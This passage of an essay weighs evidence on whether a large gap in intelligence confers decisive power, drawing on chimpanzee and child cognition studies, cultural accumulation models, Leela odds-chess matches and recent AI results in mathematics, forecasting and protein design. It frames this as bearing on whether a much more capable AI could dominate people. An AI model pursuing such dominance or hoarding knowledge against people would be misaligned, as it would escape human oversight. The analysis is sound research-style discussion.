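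If this is right, it is a counterexample to the second step of Inference A, that the gains from ability stay modest across very large gaps. The rival explanation is that humans prevail because they have language, live in large numbers and inherit knowledge accumulated over generations. On that view, the gap in power is weak evidence about what a single very intelligent being could do.

### Measuring a chimpanzee in human standard deviations

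One commenter in an online debate about Yudkowsky's diagram tried to estimate the gap from brain size. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, and it takes about 12 increases of 10 percent to triple a brain from chimpanzee to human size. That would put chimpanzees 12 human standard deviations below people. By the same method, mice would be 74 below.

The figure of 12 standard deviations depends on counting in percentages. If we subtract instead, a chimpanzee's brain is 67 percent smaller than the human average, or only about 7 standard deviations. The distance changes with the scale, as it does between Einstein and the village idiot.

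Brain size is also a poor measure of ability. The commenter put the correlation between IQ and the number of neurons at about 0.3 among people. If that slope held across species, a chimpanzee 12 standard deviations below the human average in brain size would be 3.6 below it in IQ, with a score of about 46. But many people with scores that low can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. The same slope would give a mouse an IQ of about −230. So a slope measured among people can be badly wrong for a brain of a different design, and for chimpanzees it seems to understate the gap. Size alone doesn't track ability across species either, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's.

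### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace argues that accumulated knowledge matters by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from overseas, furniture and electronics. Much of what Bob has was produced by intelligence, but mostly other people's. Grace thinks that without accumulated knowledge, human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing, just a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

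Grace adds that geniuses today live much like everyone else, because each person contributes very little to the technology that a society shares. Someone twice as clever can buy more of the same goods, but not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a mind somewhat better than one person's to match what a whole society can do.

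The comparison between Alice and Bob shows that inherited knowledge matters enormously. It doesn't show that ability matters little, because they differ far more in the knowledge they inherited than in ability. Similarly, it would be hard to tell how much a founder's skill matters by comparing companies whose funding ranges from a few thousand dollars to several million.

Anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives real examples. In the 1840s, ice trapped the two ships of John Franklin's British expedition near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. More than a hundred men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and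 the explorers did not use the local preparation method, which makes the plant safer to eat. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, so these cases are good evidence that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge, but weaker evidence about what it can do with more time. The men were hungry and often ill, and Franklin's crew was much larger than the groups that usually lived off that land. Human minds also produced the Inuit and Yandruwandha methods, though over many generations of trial and error. King could learn from his hosts how to stay alive, but a chimpanzee living with them could not have learned to make flour from nardoo. The ability to learn from others may therefore be a large part of what separates humans from chimpanzees.

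### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested this idea on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward while an experimenter moved the cups hiding it. The social tasks included watching someone solve a problem and then solving it the same way.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
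|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and did twice as well on social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if humans simply had more computing power, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every type of task.

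The equal scores on physical tasks are partly by design. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal *Science* as reporting that the researchers chose an age at which children's physical skills are about level with a chimpanzee's. The social result is still informative, because the same children were far ahead of chimpanzees on social tasks. But the equal physical scores don't show that human adults reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do. *The shifting shelf task* measured how well participants adjusted when a hidden rule changed. Chimpanzees made 52 percent of the possible switches, compared with 50 percent for three-year-olds, 59 percent for four-year-olds and 80 percent for five-year-olds. So older children did better than chimpanzees on at least one task that isn't mainly social, though the extra years bring more language and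 teaching as well as a more mature brain.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Chimpanzees were much better than children at using a stick to reach a reward (74 percent versus 23 percent), while children were better at working out from a rattle or a bump where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. About half of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from learning by demonstration, which the researchers measured with only three trials per participant. Without that task, the average social scores would be about 69 percent for children and 49 percent for chimpanzees.

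Critics doubt that comparisons between apes and children are fair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies in which the apes sat in cages and the children did not, and in which the two groups also differed in age and preparation. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* warns against treating results from deprived or traumatised apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. Nervousness probably doesn't explain the results of Herrmann and colleagues, because their apes were bolder than the children with new objects and people, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks. But the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children.

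Results from other primates fit poorly with a simple link between brain size and ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons and found that the monkeys did about as well as the great apes, despite their smaller brains. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. *The lemur baseline* added three kinds of lemur and found that the species differed on physical tasks but not significantly on social tasks.

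Social ability may have changed little among primates until the human line, or the social tests may have been too hard to reveal differences among the other species. If chimpanzees succeed 10 percent of the time at learning from a demonstration, lemurs can't do much worse.

### How quickly different species learn

Learning speed looks like a more neutral measure, because researchers can count how many attempts an animal needs to learn a task. In an oddity problem, the animal sees several objects and gets a reward for choosing the one that differs from the rest. Participants in the debate about Yudkowsky's diagram have cited results from oddity problems.

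| Group | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 760 |
| Best humans | 138 |

The figures appear to come from a 1968 paper by Strong, Drash and Hedges on a harder version of the problem, in which the other objects are not identical but share a feature such as colour. The person who posted them concluded that the best and worst humans are about as far apart as the worst humans and monkeys. The gaps are similar in number of trials, at 622 and 710. But the best humans learned 5.5 times as fast as the slowest humans, who learned only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys. The slowest humans were small children, so much of the human range may reflect age and schooling.

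Other studies of the problem give very different numbers. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) reports that apes in a 1961 experiment needed 530 to 640 trials, fewer than the children in the later study, while monkeys needed 940 to 2,060. Thomas and Frost's own squirrel monkeys took 970 trials on average to master the easiest version.

Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave six versions of the task to 60 college students, who needed a median of between 9 and 23.5 trials, depending on the version. To pass, a student had to choose correctly nine times out of ten, so the minimum was 9 trials, which 22 students achieved. The students seem about a hundred times as fast as the squirrel monkeys on the easiest version, but the monkeys had to meet a stricter standard (36 correct out of 40). The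 students also had much less to work out, because an experimenter could tell them in words, before the first trial, that each display contained a correct object and that they should press its panel.

An animal's score on a learning test can depend as much on its senses as on its ability to learn. Thomas (2019), in *Oddity*, describes a test in which an animal chooses between two new objects and gets food for picking the right one. Once it has learned how the test works, it should be correct from the second attempt with each new pair, because the first attempt shows which object is right. A chimpanzee reached about 95 percent correct on the second attempt after 150 pairs, while a rat reached only 55 percent after 1,000. The psychologist J. M. Warren first thought the test was a good way to compare species, but later decided that it reflected eyesight more than learning. When researchers used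 smells in a similar test, four rats averaged 87 percent on the second attempt after only 15 problems.

Learning speed doesn't follow brain size closely either. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* gives the average number of trials that different animals needed to learn which of two images brought a reward. Spider monkeys needed 177, marmosets 180, rhesus macaques 200, mice 400 and rats 640. Chimpanzees, which have much larger brains than any of these, needed 300 in one study and 1,260 in another.

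A fish can outperform apes at a task that suits it. In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, animals were offered two plates of food and could eat from both only if they ate from the right one first. All six adult cleaner fish learned the right order within 100 trials, as did two of four chimpanzees, but none of the capuchins or orangutans did. The researchers had modelled the task on the life of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish.

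Humans do better than macaques when the rule keeps changing. In *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that well-trained macaques took three times as long as people to work out a new rule. That gap is large, but it is tiny compared with the difference in power between the species. Either these tests miss the abilities that matter most, or small differences in ability can have enormous effects.

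### How a small difference could have a large effect

Culture can't be a complete alternative to intelligence, because culture accumulates only in species with some minimum level of ability. Their members must copy one another accurately enough to keep what earlier generations learned. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, there is little evidence that apes explicitly teach their young. Adults mostly tolerate juveniles watching them.

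A simple model shows how this could create a threshold. Suppose each generation of a species keeps a share r of what the last one knew and makes new discoveries worth a share d of it, so knowledge is multiplied by r + d every generation. If r is 95 percent and d is 4 percent, knowledge shrinks by 1 percent a generation and eventually almost disappears. If a second species has the same r but a d of 6 percent, its individuals are only one and a half times as inventive, but its knowledge grows by 1 percent a generation. After 1,000 generations (about 25,000 years), it knows 21,000 times as much as when it started. Raising r to 97 percent while keeping d at 4 percent would have the same effect.

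The numbers are invented, and real growth also depends on how many people there are to make discoveries and remember them. Still, the model shows that culture can explain most of the gap in power even if a modest difference in ability made that culture possible.

It also suggests why being cleverer than your neighbours is so much less of an advantage than being human. If members of a group share their discoveries, an inventive person makes everyone better off and gains only a small advantage over the others. Chimpanzees can't take part in human culture, so human discoveries gave humans an advantage that chimpanzees couldn't copy. Whether a much more capable mind would dominate people may therefore depend partly on whether it kept its discoveries to itself. Grace expects AI systems to sell most of their intellectual work instead of building up a private stock of knowledge.

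A reader of the online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* cites a saying that humans have only just enough intelligence to take over the world, since their ancestors would have done it sooner if they had been clever enough. The argument is that culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species intelligent enough to take over would transform the world before it could evolve much further. All of humanity would therefore be only just above the minimum.

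This is plausible but far from certain. People with brains about as large as ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, which left plenty of time for more evolution. And even if humans are barely above the minimum, they could still be close to an upper limit.

Grace's example of elephants and gnats is a good objection to any simple rule that the cleverer species wins. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule them and have no obvious advantage in controlling the environment. One reply is that elephants and gnats hardly compete, so elephants have little to win. But people want to get rid of mosquitoes, and have managed it only in some places, because mosquitoes are numerous and breed quickly. The elephant example fits the idea of a threshold fairly well. Neither elephants nor gnats have a culture that accumulates as human culture does, so a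 big difference in intelligence produces little difference in power.

### Whether humans have already taken the last big step

*How Smart Are Humans?* proposes that only humans can use complex language, and that they are otherwise just somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps by a factor of 1.5. If gaining language was a single step, repeating it could not bring as large a gain. The essay suggests that AI might then produce geniuses but not godlike minds.

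A stronger version of this claim uses an analogy with computers. Any computer that meets a fairly low minimum standard can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar sense, because they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Chimpanzees are below the threshold for this universality. If Deutsch is right, no mind could surpass people in the way that people surpass chimpanzees.

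One weakness is that a mind may be unable to do in practice what it can do in principle. A person with a pencil can follow any computer program, but a billion steps at one per second would take about 32 years. People also forget, make mistakes and die. It is also unclear whether language can express everything. A numeral system that can represent any whole number may have no way to represent a fraction, and people who had never thought of fractions wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

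Language is also much easier to recognize as a decisive step now that we have seen what humans did with it. Someone who had seen only apes might have described language as slightly better calls and gestures, and we could be making the same mistake about improvements on human minds. One reader of the essay replied that AI systems could pass on knowledge by copying a whole mind, which would be far better than explaining things in words.

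Universality would not protect people in a contest, either. A beginner at chess knows the same rules as the world champion and can follow an explanation of any move, but still loses nearly every game. If humans are universal, they could still lose to a much more capable opponent, though unlike chimpanzees they might eventually understand how it had beaten them.

### Separating brains from everything else

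The human case shows that a gap in mental abilities can be decisive, as long as those abilities include language and learning from others. It is fair to include them because both depend on the brain. This refutes the claim that such a gap could never matter much, however large it was. But humans prevailed as a whole species, and one unarmed person in a forest full of chimpanzees would not be in charge. There are billions of people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, but we can't treat those numbers as a separate cause. They are partly a result of human success, because farming feeds far more people than foraging.

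To tell how much each advantage contributed, researchers would need cases that don't exist, such as a species with human brains and no language, or one with language and an otherwise apelike brain. Children who grew up without language come closest, but readers of *How Smart Are Humans?* point out that the well-documented cases are few and hard to interpret. A girl called Genie spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a language, but she had also suffered severe abuse and had very little stimulation.

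Two comparisons suggest that brains and culture are each nearly useless for gaining power without the other. Alice's brain was probably much like Bob's, yet for most of the time that such brains have existed, people lived in small bands and had little power over the fate of chimpanzees. A few families have raised chimpanzees at home, surrounded by human language and tools, but the chimpanzees did not learn to talk or read. If power depends on ability multiplied by inherited knowledge, as the founders' output depended on skill multiplied by money, we can't divide the human lead into a part due to brains and a part due to culture.

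## Drawing on machines that outperform the best people

Chess lets us measure a large gap in ability more cleanly than the comparison with chimpanzees does. The best programs play far better than any person, and they can start a game without one of their pieces. If organisers remove more material until the two sides score equally, the amount removed shows how large an advantage in resources is needed to offset the gap in skill.

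### Matches with missing pieces

Most recent handicap games involve Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program built around a neural network. Volunteers run special versions of it on the website Lichess. These versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, according to Larry Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Kaufman is a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, and runs the program on home computers.

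The table lists the main contests. The fourth column gives the human's starting time and the seconds added after each move. Leela moved quickly in every contest.

| Date | Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Points, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
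| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
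| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so comparing their matches shows how much Leela improved in nine months. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in the games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds, Leela scored 1.5 points out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang. That is a gain of about 430 rating points, though it rests on only sixteen games. The main change was a network trained specially for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine without such training, scored 7 points out of 21 against grandmasters at the handicap and time limit that Lenderman later faced.

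The human's thinking time made a big difference when Leela started without a knight. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, managed only one draw in nine quick games. Benjamin, a grandmaster with a much lower rating (2473, down from a peak of 2620), had an hour for each game and narrowly won his match, with two wins, one loss and five draws (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

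A rook is a bigger handicap than a knight, but not by as much as players expected. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose with an extra rook. The Jerusalem event tested rook odds more carefully. The players sat together in a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and won money for wins and draws. Their ratings averaged 2166, and Leela, playing without a rook, scored as well against them as a player rated 2321 would with all the pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) also used another engine to measure the accuracy of the humans' moves. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Most of the players were between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so Leela's true level may have been higher than 2321.

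In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. International Masters (the title below grandmaster) and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with 3 minutes per player plus 1 second per move. Only Xiong had a winning score, and the next best player lost 25–32, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Xiong had a losing record on the first day and credited the eventual win to earlier practice against the version without a queen. People can therefore close part of the gap by learning how the machine plays, if they can first play and lose many games against it.

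Ordinary online results probably overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing stay at the same one. Leela's fast replies also tempt people to hurry, and one reader admitted resigning earlier than usual because a rematch was always available. Organised matches avoid most of these problems.

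### How an engine wins from a losing position

A player who never made a mistake would beat any opponent if given an extra rook. Handicap chess therefore measures how well an engine can get people to make mistakes, and an ordinary engine is surprisingly bad at this. Its search assumes the best reply to every move, so when it starts a piece down, it rates every move as losing and picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine.

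The handicap networks learn instead from games between an engine with a piece missing and a network that imitates human play. After 100,000 to 500,000 such games, the engine can look for moves that people tend to answer wrongly. It also avoids trading pieces, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In Jerusalem, Leela won through complications that masters can usually solve given enough time. It gradually reduced its disadvantage until an opponent's serious mistake made the game close, then won through the opponent's smaller mistakes.

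Searching deeper could even make the engine play worse. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that deeper searches refute the engine's own traps. The team therefore limited the engine to about 20,000 positions per move when it played without a knight, which took roughly a second, and to 800 when it played without a queen. Blass replied that the search itself was at fault because a proper one would allow for the opponent's likely mistakes, and Kaufman agreed. The limit was partly guesswork. After a bad first day against Benjamin, the team raised it to 30,000, and results improved.

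So the engine's advantage comes from both great skill at chess and close training on how people make mistakes. That training matters for the wider dispute because a more intelligent opponent that knew little about people might do worse than these matches suggest. Results might be better for an opponent that had studied the particular person it was playing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that Leela's training used a model of human players in general, and that the engine could in principle learn an individual's weaknesses from past games.

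### What each piece is worth in rating points

In 2024, Kaufman published estimates of how many rating points different pieces are worth in games with 10 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. A piece's value is the rating gap at which the stronger player could give up that piece and still have an even game.

| Stronger player's rating | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 259 | 329 | 609 |
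| 1800 | 307 | 389 | 704 |
| 2000 | 363 | 456 | 809 |
| 2900 (Magnus Carlsen) | 700 | 900 | about 1,500 |

In the last queen figure, the opponent also moves first. Starting without a knight makes a player rated 2000 even with someone rated 363 points lower, and Carlsen even with someone rated 700 points lower. With all the pieces on the board, the 2000-rated player would score about 89 percent against that opponent, and Carlsen would score about 98 percent against his.

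An extra knight makes up for almost twice as large a skill gap for Carlsen as for a good club player. Kaufman explains that weaker players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra piece has little effect on the result. Among average eight-year-olds, he thought, a knight might be worth only 50 rating points. This complicates Grace's question about why intelligence should outweigh money, allies and social standing. In chess at least, extra resources give less protection to less skilled players, who are more likely to waste them.

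In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had the engine Stockfish play itself at 20 search depths and with 21 sets of missing pieces, which gave 420 versions of the player. The weakest and strongest versions lost more rating points from a missing piece than those in the middle did. This differs from Kaufman's estimates, possibly because even the weakest version was rated about 1600, and an engine that looks one move ahead does not overlook a free piece as a human beginner does. Hintze also had to stretch and refit the ratings several times to put them on a human scale, so the pattern may partly reflect the method.

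The number of rating points a piece is worth is less certain for an engine far above human level. After the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that in slow games Leela would be level with a player rated about 2600 when it plays without a knight, and about 2400 when it plays without a rook. How many points each piece is worth depends on Leela's normal rating on the human scale, which nobody knows because people hardly ever beat it. If the rating is 3400, the figure Hintze used for Stockfish, a knight is worth 800 points and a rook 1,000. If it is 4000, which Kaufman expects for perfect play, they are worth 1,400 and 1,600. Some of the increase over Carlsen's figures may come from the slower games, since extra material counts for more when people have time to use it.

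Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, was fairly sure that the engine would win every game against any human from the normal starting position, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands. If the engine starts without a knight, the best players do not fare much better in quick games, but in slow games the advantage makes a strong grandmaster about even with the engine.

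No amount of skill can overcome a large enough handicap. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, but beat Leela after roughly nine tries when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader traded pieces whenever possible. This eventually left Leela with only a few possible moves each turn, so it had less opportunity to use its skill and the reader could check that each move was harmless.

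These matches partly support both sides of the dispute. Masters with an extra rook failed to beat the machine surprisingly often, even though many people expect an advantage in resources to outweigh an advantage in intelligence. But the weaker side can still win with enough material, enough time and a simple enough position. In chess, both players also see the whole board, nobody can bring in more pieces, and the rules never change. Outside chess, an abler side might use an early lead to acquire more resources, and a weaker side might find allies or refuse to compete.

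### How long machines took to cross the human range

Handicap matches measure how far machines have surpassed people. The time machines took to improve from ordinary human performance to the best gives another indication of how wide the human range is.

Chess programs took four decades to climb from a rating of about 1300 to 2800, or roughly 38 points a year, according to AI Impacts. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 another beat the second-highest-rated player in history. Progress was faster on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's program took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best, but that was only the top of the human range.

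How far machines could pull ahead after passing people differed between games. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A careful human can therefore draw against even a perfect machine, as in tic-tac-toe, though it is far harder. Chess left much more room for machines to improve. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but in 2008 a leading engine that started without one of its knights still lost all four games to a FIDE Master, a player two titles below grandmaster. Engines took until late 2024, 27 years after Deep Blue's win, to become strong enough to beat a grandmaster convincingly at that handicap in games of moderate length.

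Progress in mathematics has been much faster. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reported that the company's AI scored 28 points out of 42 on the leading competition for secondary-school students, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, another of the company's systems scored 35 within the students' time limit. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day.

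Only 28 months separate the silver medal from the Riemann hypothesis. Comparing this with forty years of chess is not quite fair, because a silver medallist is already far above an ordinary student. But at their average rate of improvement, chess programs would have taken about sixteen years to gain even the last 600 rating points below the world champion.

With the Riemann hypothesis, a gap in ability completely decided the outcome, since generations of excellent mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it. Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together, not of how they would do in a contest. Other famous problems, including P versus NP and the Hodge conjecture,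 were still unsolved in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. Nobody knows whether those need slightly more ability or far more.

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on effort as well as distance, so it is not a safe guide to how wide the range is. Grace used the slow crossing in chess as evidence that the human range is wide. By the same reasoning, the fast crossing in mathematics would mean that the range there is narrow. But companies have spent far more on recent AI systems than anyone spent on chess programs in the 1960s. AI Impacts itself warned that past crossing times become less informative when progress comes about differently, and that its best-documented cases were board games. The recent pace weakens the argument from chess, but it doesn't show that people are close together in ability.

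### Forecasting and protein design

Forecasters don't have a complete set of rules to work from, as a chess engine does, and they can't check in advance whether a forecast will turn out right, as a computer can check a proof.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in October 2025, compared AI models with superforecasters. On its scale, a perfect forecaster scores zero and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The model's improvement over always answering 50 percent was therefore 88 percent as large as the superforecasters'. The institute's trend line projected that models would catch up around November 2026, so these scores are too old to show who is ahead now.

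Superforecasters left little room for improvement on this set of questions. They had improved on blind guessing by 0.169, and a forecaster who knew the future would improve on them by only about 0.08. Some of that remaining error is presumably unavoidable, as in the survival forecasts, so a machine could clearly be the best forecaster in the world and still be wrong nearly as often as the people it had beaten. Such a slight edge might be worth a fortune to someone who makes thousands of small bets, because the gains add up, but it would help much less with a single decision.

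Experiments can test whether a designed protein works. OpenAI (2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins to attach to five chosen targets, a task usually done by specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News (2026), in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result is not due to the general models alone. The 11 percent figure also doesn't show how the models compare with people, because that would require human designers to attempt the same targets.

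The figure is more useful for showing what extra ability would save. If each design has an 11 percent chance of working, independently of the others, a laboratory must test 26 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With a designer whose success rate was twice as high, at 22 percent, it would need to test only 13. That saves materials, but it may save hardly any time, because a laboratory can often test 26 proteins side by side about as quickly as 13. Even a designer who was always right would need one round of tests before anyone else could be sure of it. In this case, the need for experiments limited what ability could achieve on its own.

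### Ability, speed and number

A machine can outperform people by thinking better, thinking faster, or running many copies at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). Results like this one combine all three advantages.

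Together the agents worked for 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. One agent of the same ability might have needed a century to find the proof, if it could have kept going that long. Competent work on an enormous scale might explain the 88-hour result as well as brilliance would, though the two look the same to a person waiting for the answer.

Credit for the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea did come from people, the agents' advantage was in carrying it out quickly rather than in thinking of it.

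Numbers can make up for limited ability when a correct answer is easy to recognise. Suppose each agent works alone and has a probability p of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a single agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, it is almost certain to fail, but 10,000 agents working independently have a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and 30,000 have a 95 percent chance. A computer can then pick out a valid proof from thousands of failures. If the problem is beyond the agents, so that each has no chance of solving it, adding more won't help. Real agents can also share partial results, which may make a group much better than these figures suggest.

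Adding more people helps less in forecasting than in finding proofs, because nobody can tell in advance which of 10,000 forecasts is best. Averaging the forecasts removes the errors that differ between forecasters but leaves the errors they share. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging even an unlimited number of forecasts can only halve that variance. Copies of one AI model probably share more of their errors than different people do, so 10,000 copies could be much less useful for forecasting than for finding proofs.

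Chess gives a rough estimate of how much thinking speed matters. Leela Chess Zero reports that when the engine played without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in quick games against top grandmasters, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, or 2417 counting only the titled players. In a 60-move game, the quick limit gives a person about 5 minutes and the slow one about 2 hours, 24 times as long. Each doubling of the human's thinking time therefore lowered the engine's performance by roughly 110 to 130 rating points. The estimate is crude because the two groups of opponents were so different.

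At that rate, a player 1,000 points behind would need roughly 200 to 650 times as long to play equally well. A two-hour game would take about three to eight weeks of continuous thought, assuming each doubling of time helped as much as the last. Later doublings would probably help less, because a player who doesn't understand a position can study it for a month without finding the right plan.

Very fast games have the opposite problem, because they reward things other than thought. In the discussion with Blass, Kaufman reported that Leela, playing without a queen, had scored 81 percent in 446 one-minute games against very highly rated players. Blass pointed out that moving a mouse quickly helps at that speed but not in a slow game. According to Kaufman, the best players came out ahead with just one extra second a move. Much of Leela's advantage in the one-minute games therefore came from speed.

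Leela's improvement between its matches against Navara and Liang is the best evidence here of a gain in skill. Both grandmasters played most of their games at the same time limit, and Leela improved mainly by learning what people overlook. That kind of gain would carry over to slower games better than a gain from a faster computer, since Leela was already using only a second or so of its time.

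## Extrapolating from small gaps to large ones

Handicap matches show how much material offsets a very large gap in skill, but only in chess. To judge what such a gap would do in business, politics or war, people usually extrapolate from differences between humans. Human data can't show which extrapolation is right, because curves that almost coincide within the human range can be far apart outside it.

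### Three curves that fit the same people

Suppose ability and some outcome correlate at 0.3, about as strongly as IQ and income did in Zagorsky's data. If both are in standard deviations, a person's outcome is 0.3 times their ability, plus scatter from everything else. When two people are d standard deviations apart in ability, the abler one does better with probability

Φ(0.3d/√(2(1 − 0.3²))),

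where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The top of the fraction is the abler person's average lead, and the bottom is how much the scatter differs between two people. The chance is 59 percent at a gap of one standard deviation, 81 percent at four and 99.6 percent at twelve. If the line stays straight, a weak correlation among people is compatible with near-certain victory across a large enough gap, as Inference B requires.

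The curve 0.9·tanh(z/3), where z is ability relative to the average, is an alternative to the straight line 0.3z. It is almost straight near zero and levels off at 0.9 as z increases. Within two standard deviations of the average, where about 95 percent of people are, it differs from the line by less than 0.08 standard deviations of the outcome. Another curve, 0.9·sinh(z/3), gets steeper instead of flatter and stays even closer to the line over the same range. The table gives the chance of doing better than a person of average ability.

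| Ability above average | Straight line | Flattening curve | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 59% | 58% | 59% |
| 2 SDs | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| 4 SDs | 81% | 72% | 88% |
| 12 SDs | 99.6% | 75% | almost 100% |

On the flattening curve, no amount of ability raises the chance above 75 percent.

Researchers would have trouble detecting this flattening. Adding a squared term to the model wouldn't reveal it, because the curve bends in opposite directions above and below the average, and the two bends cancel out. A cubed term would reveal it but would explain only about 0.04 percent more of the variation, so a study would need roughly 20,000 people to detect it reliably. If the line were straight until four standard deviations above the average and flat after that, the change would be even harder to detect, since only about one person in 30,000 is beyond that point. Correcting for range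 restriction doesn't help, because the correction assumes a straight line.

How much a 75 percent chance of winning matters depends on what causes the scatter. If the cause is fresh luck each time, the abler side would win nearly every long series, as in the earlier chess example. If the scatter comes from lasting advantages such as inherited money, the same quarter of opponents would win however often the contest was repeated.

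### What twelve standard deviations could mean

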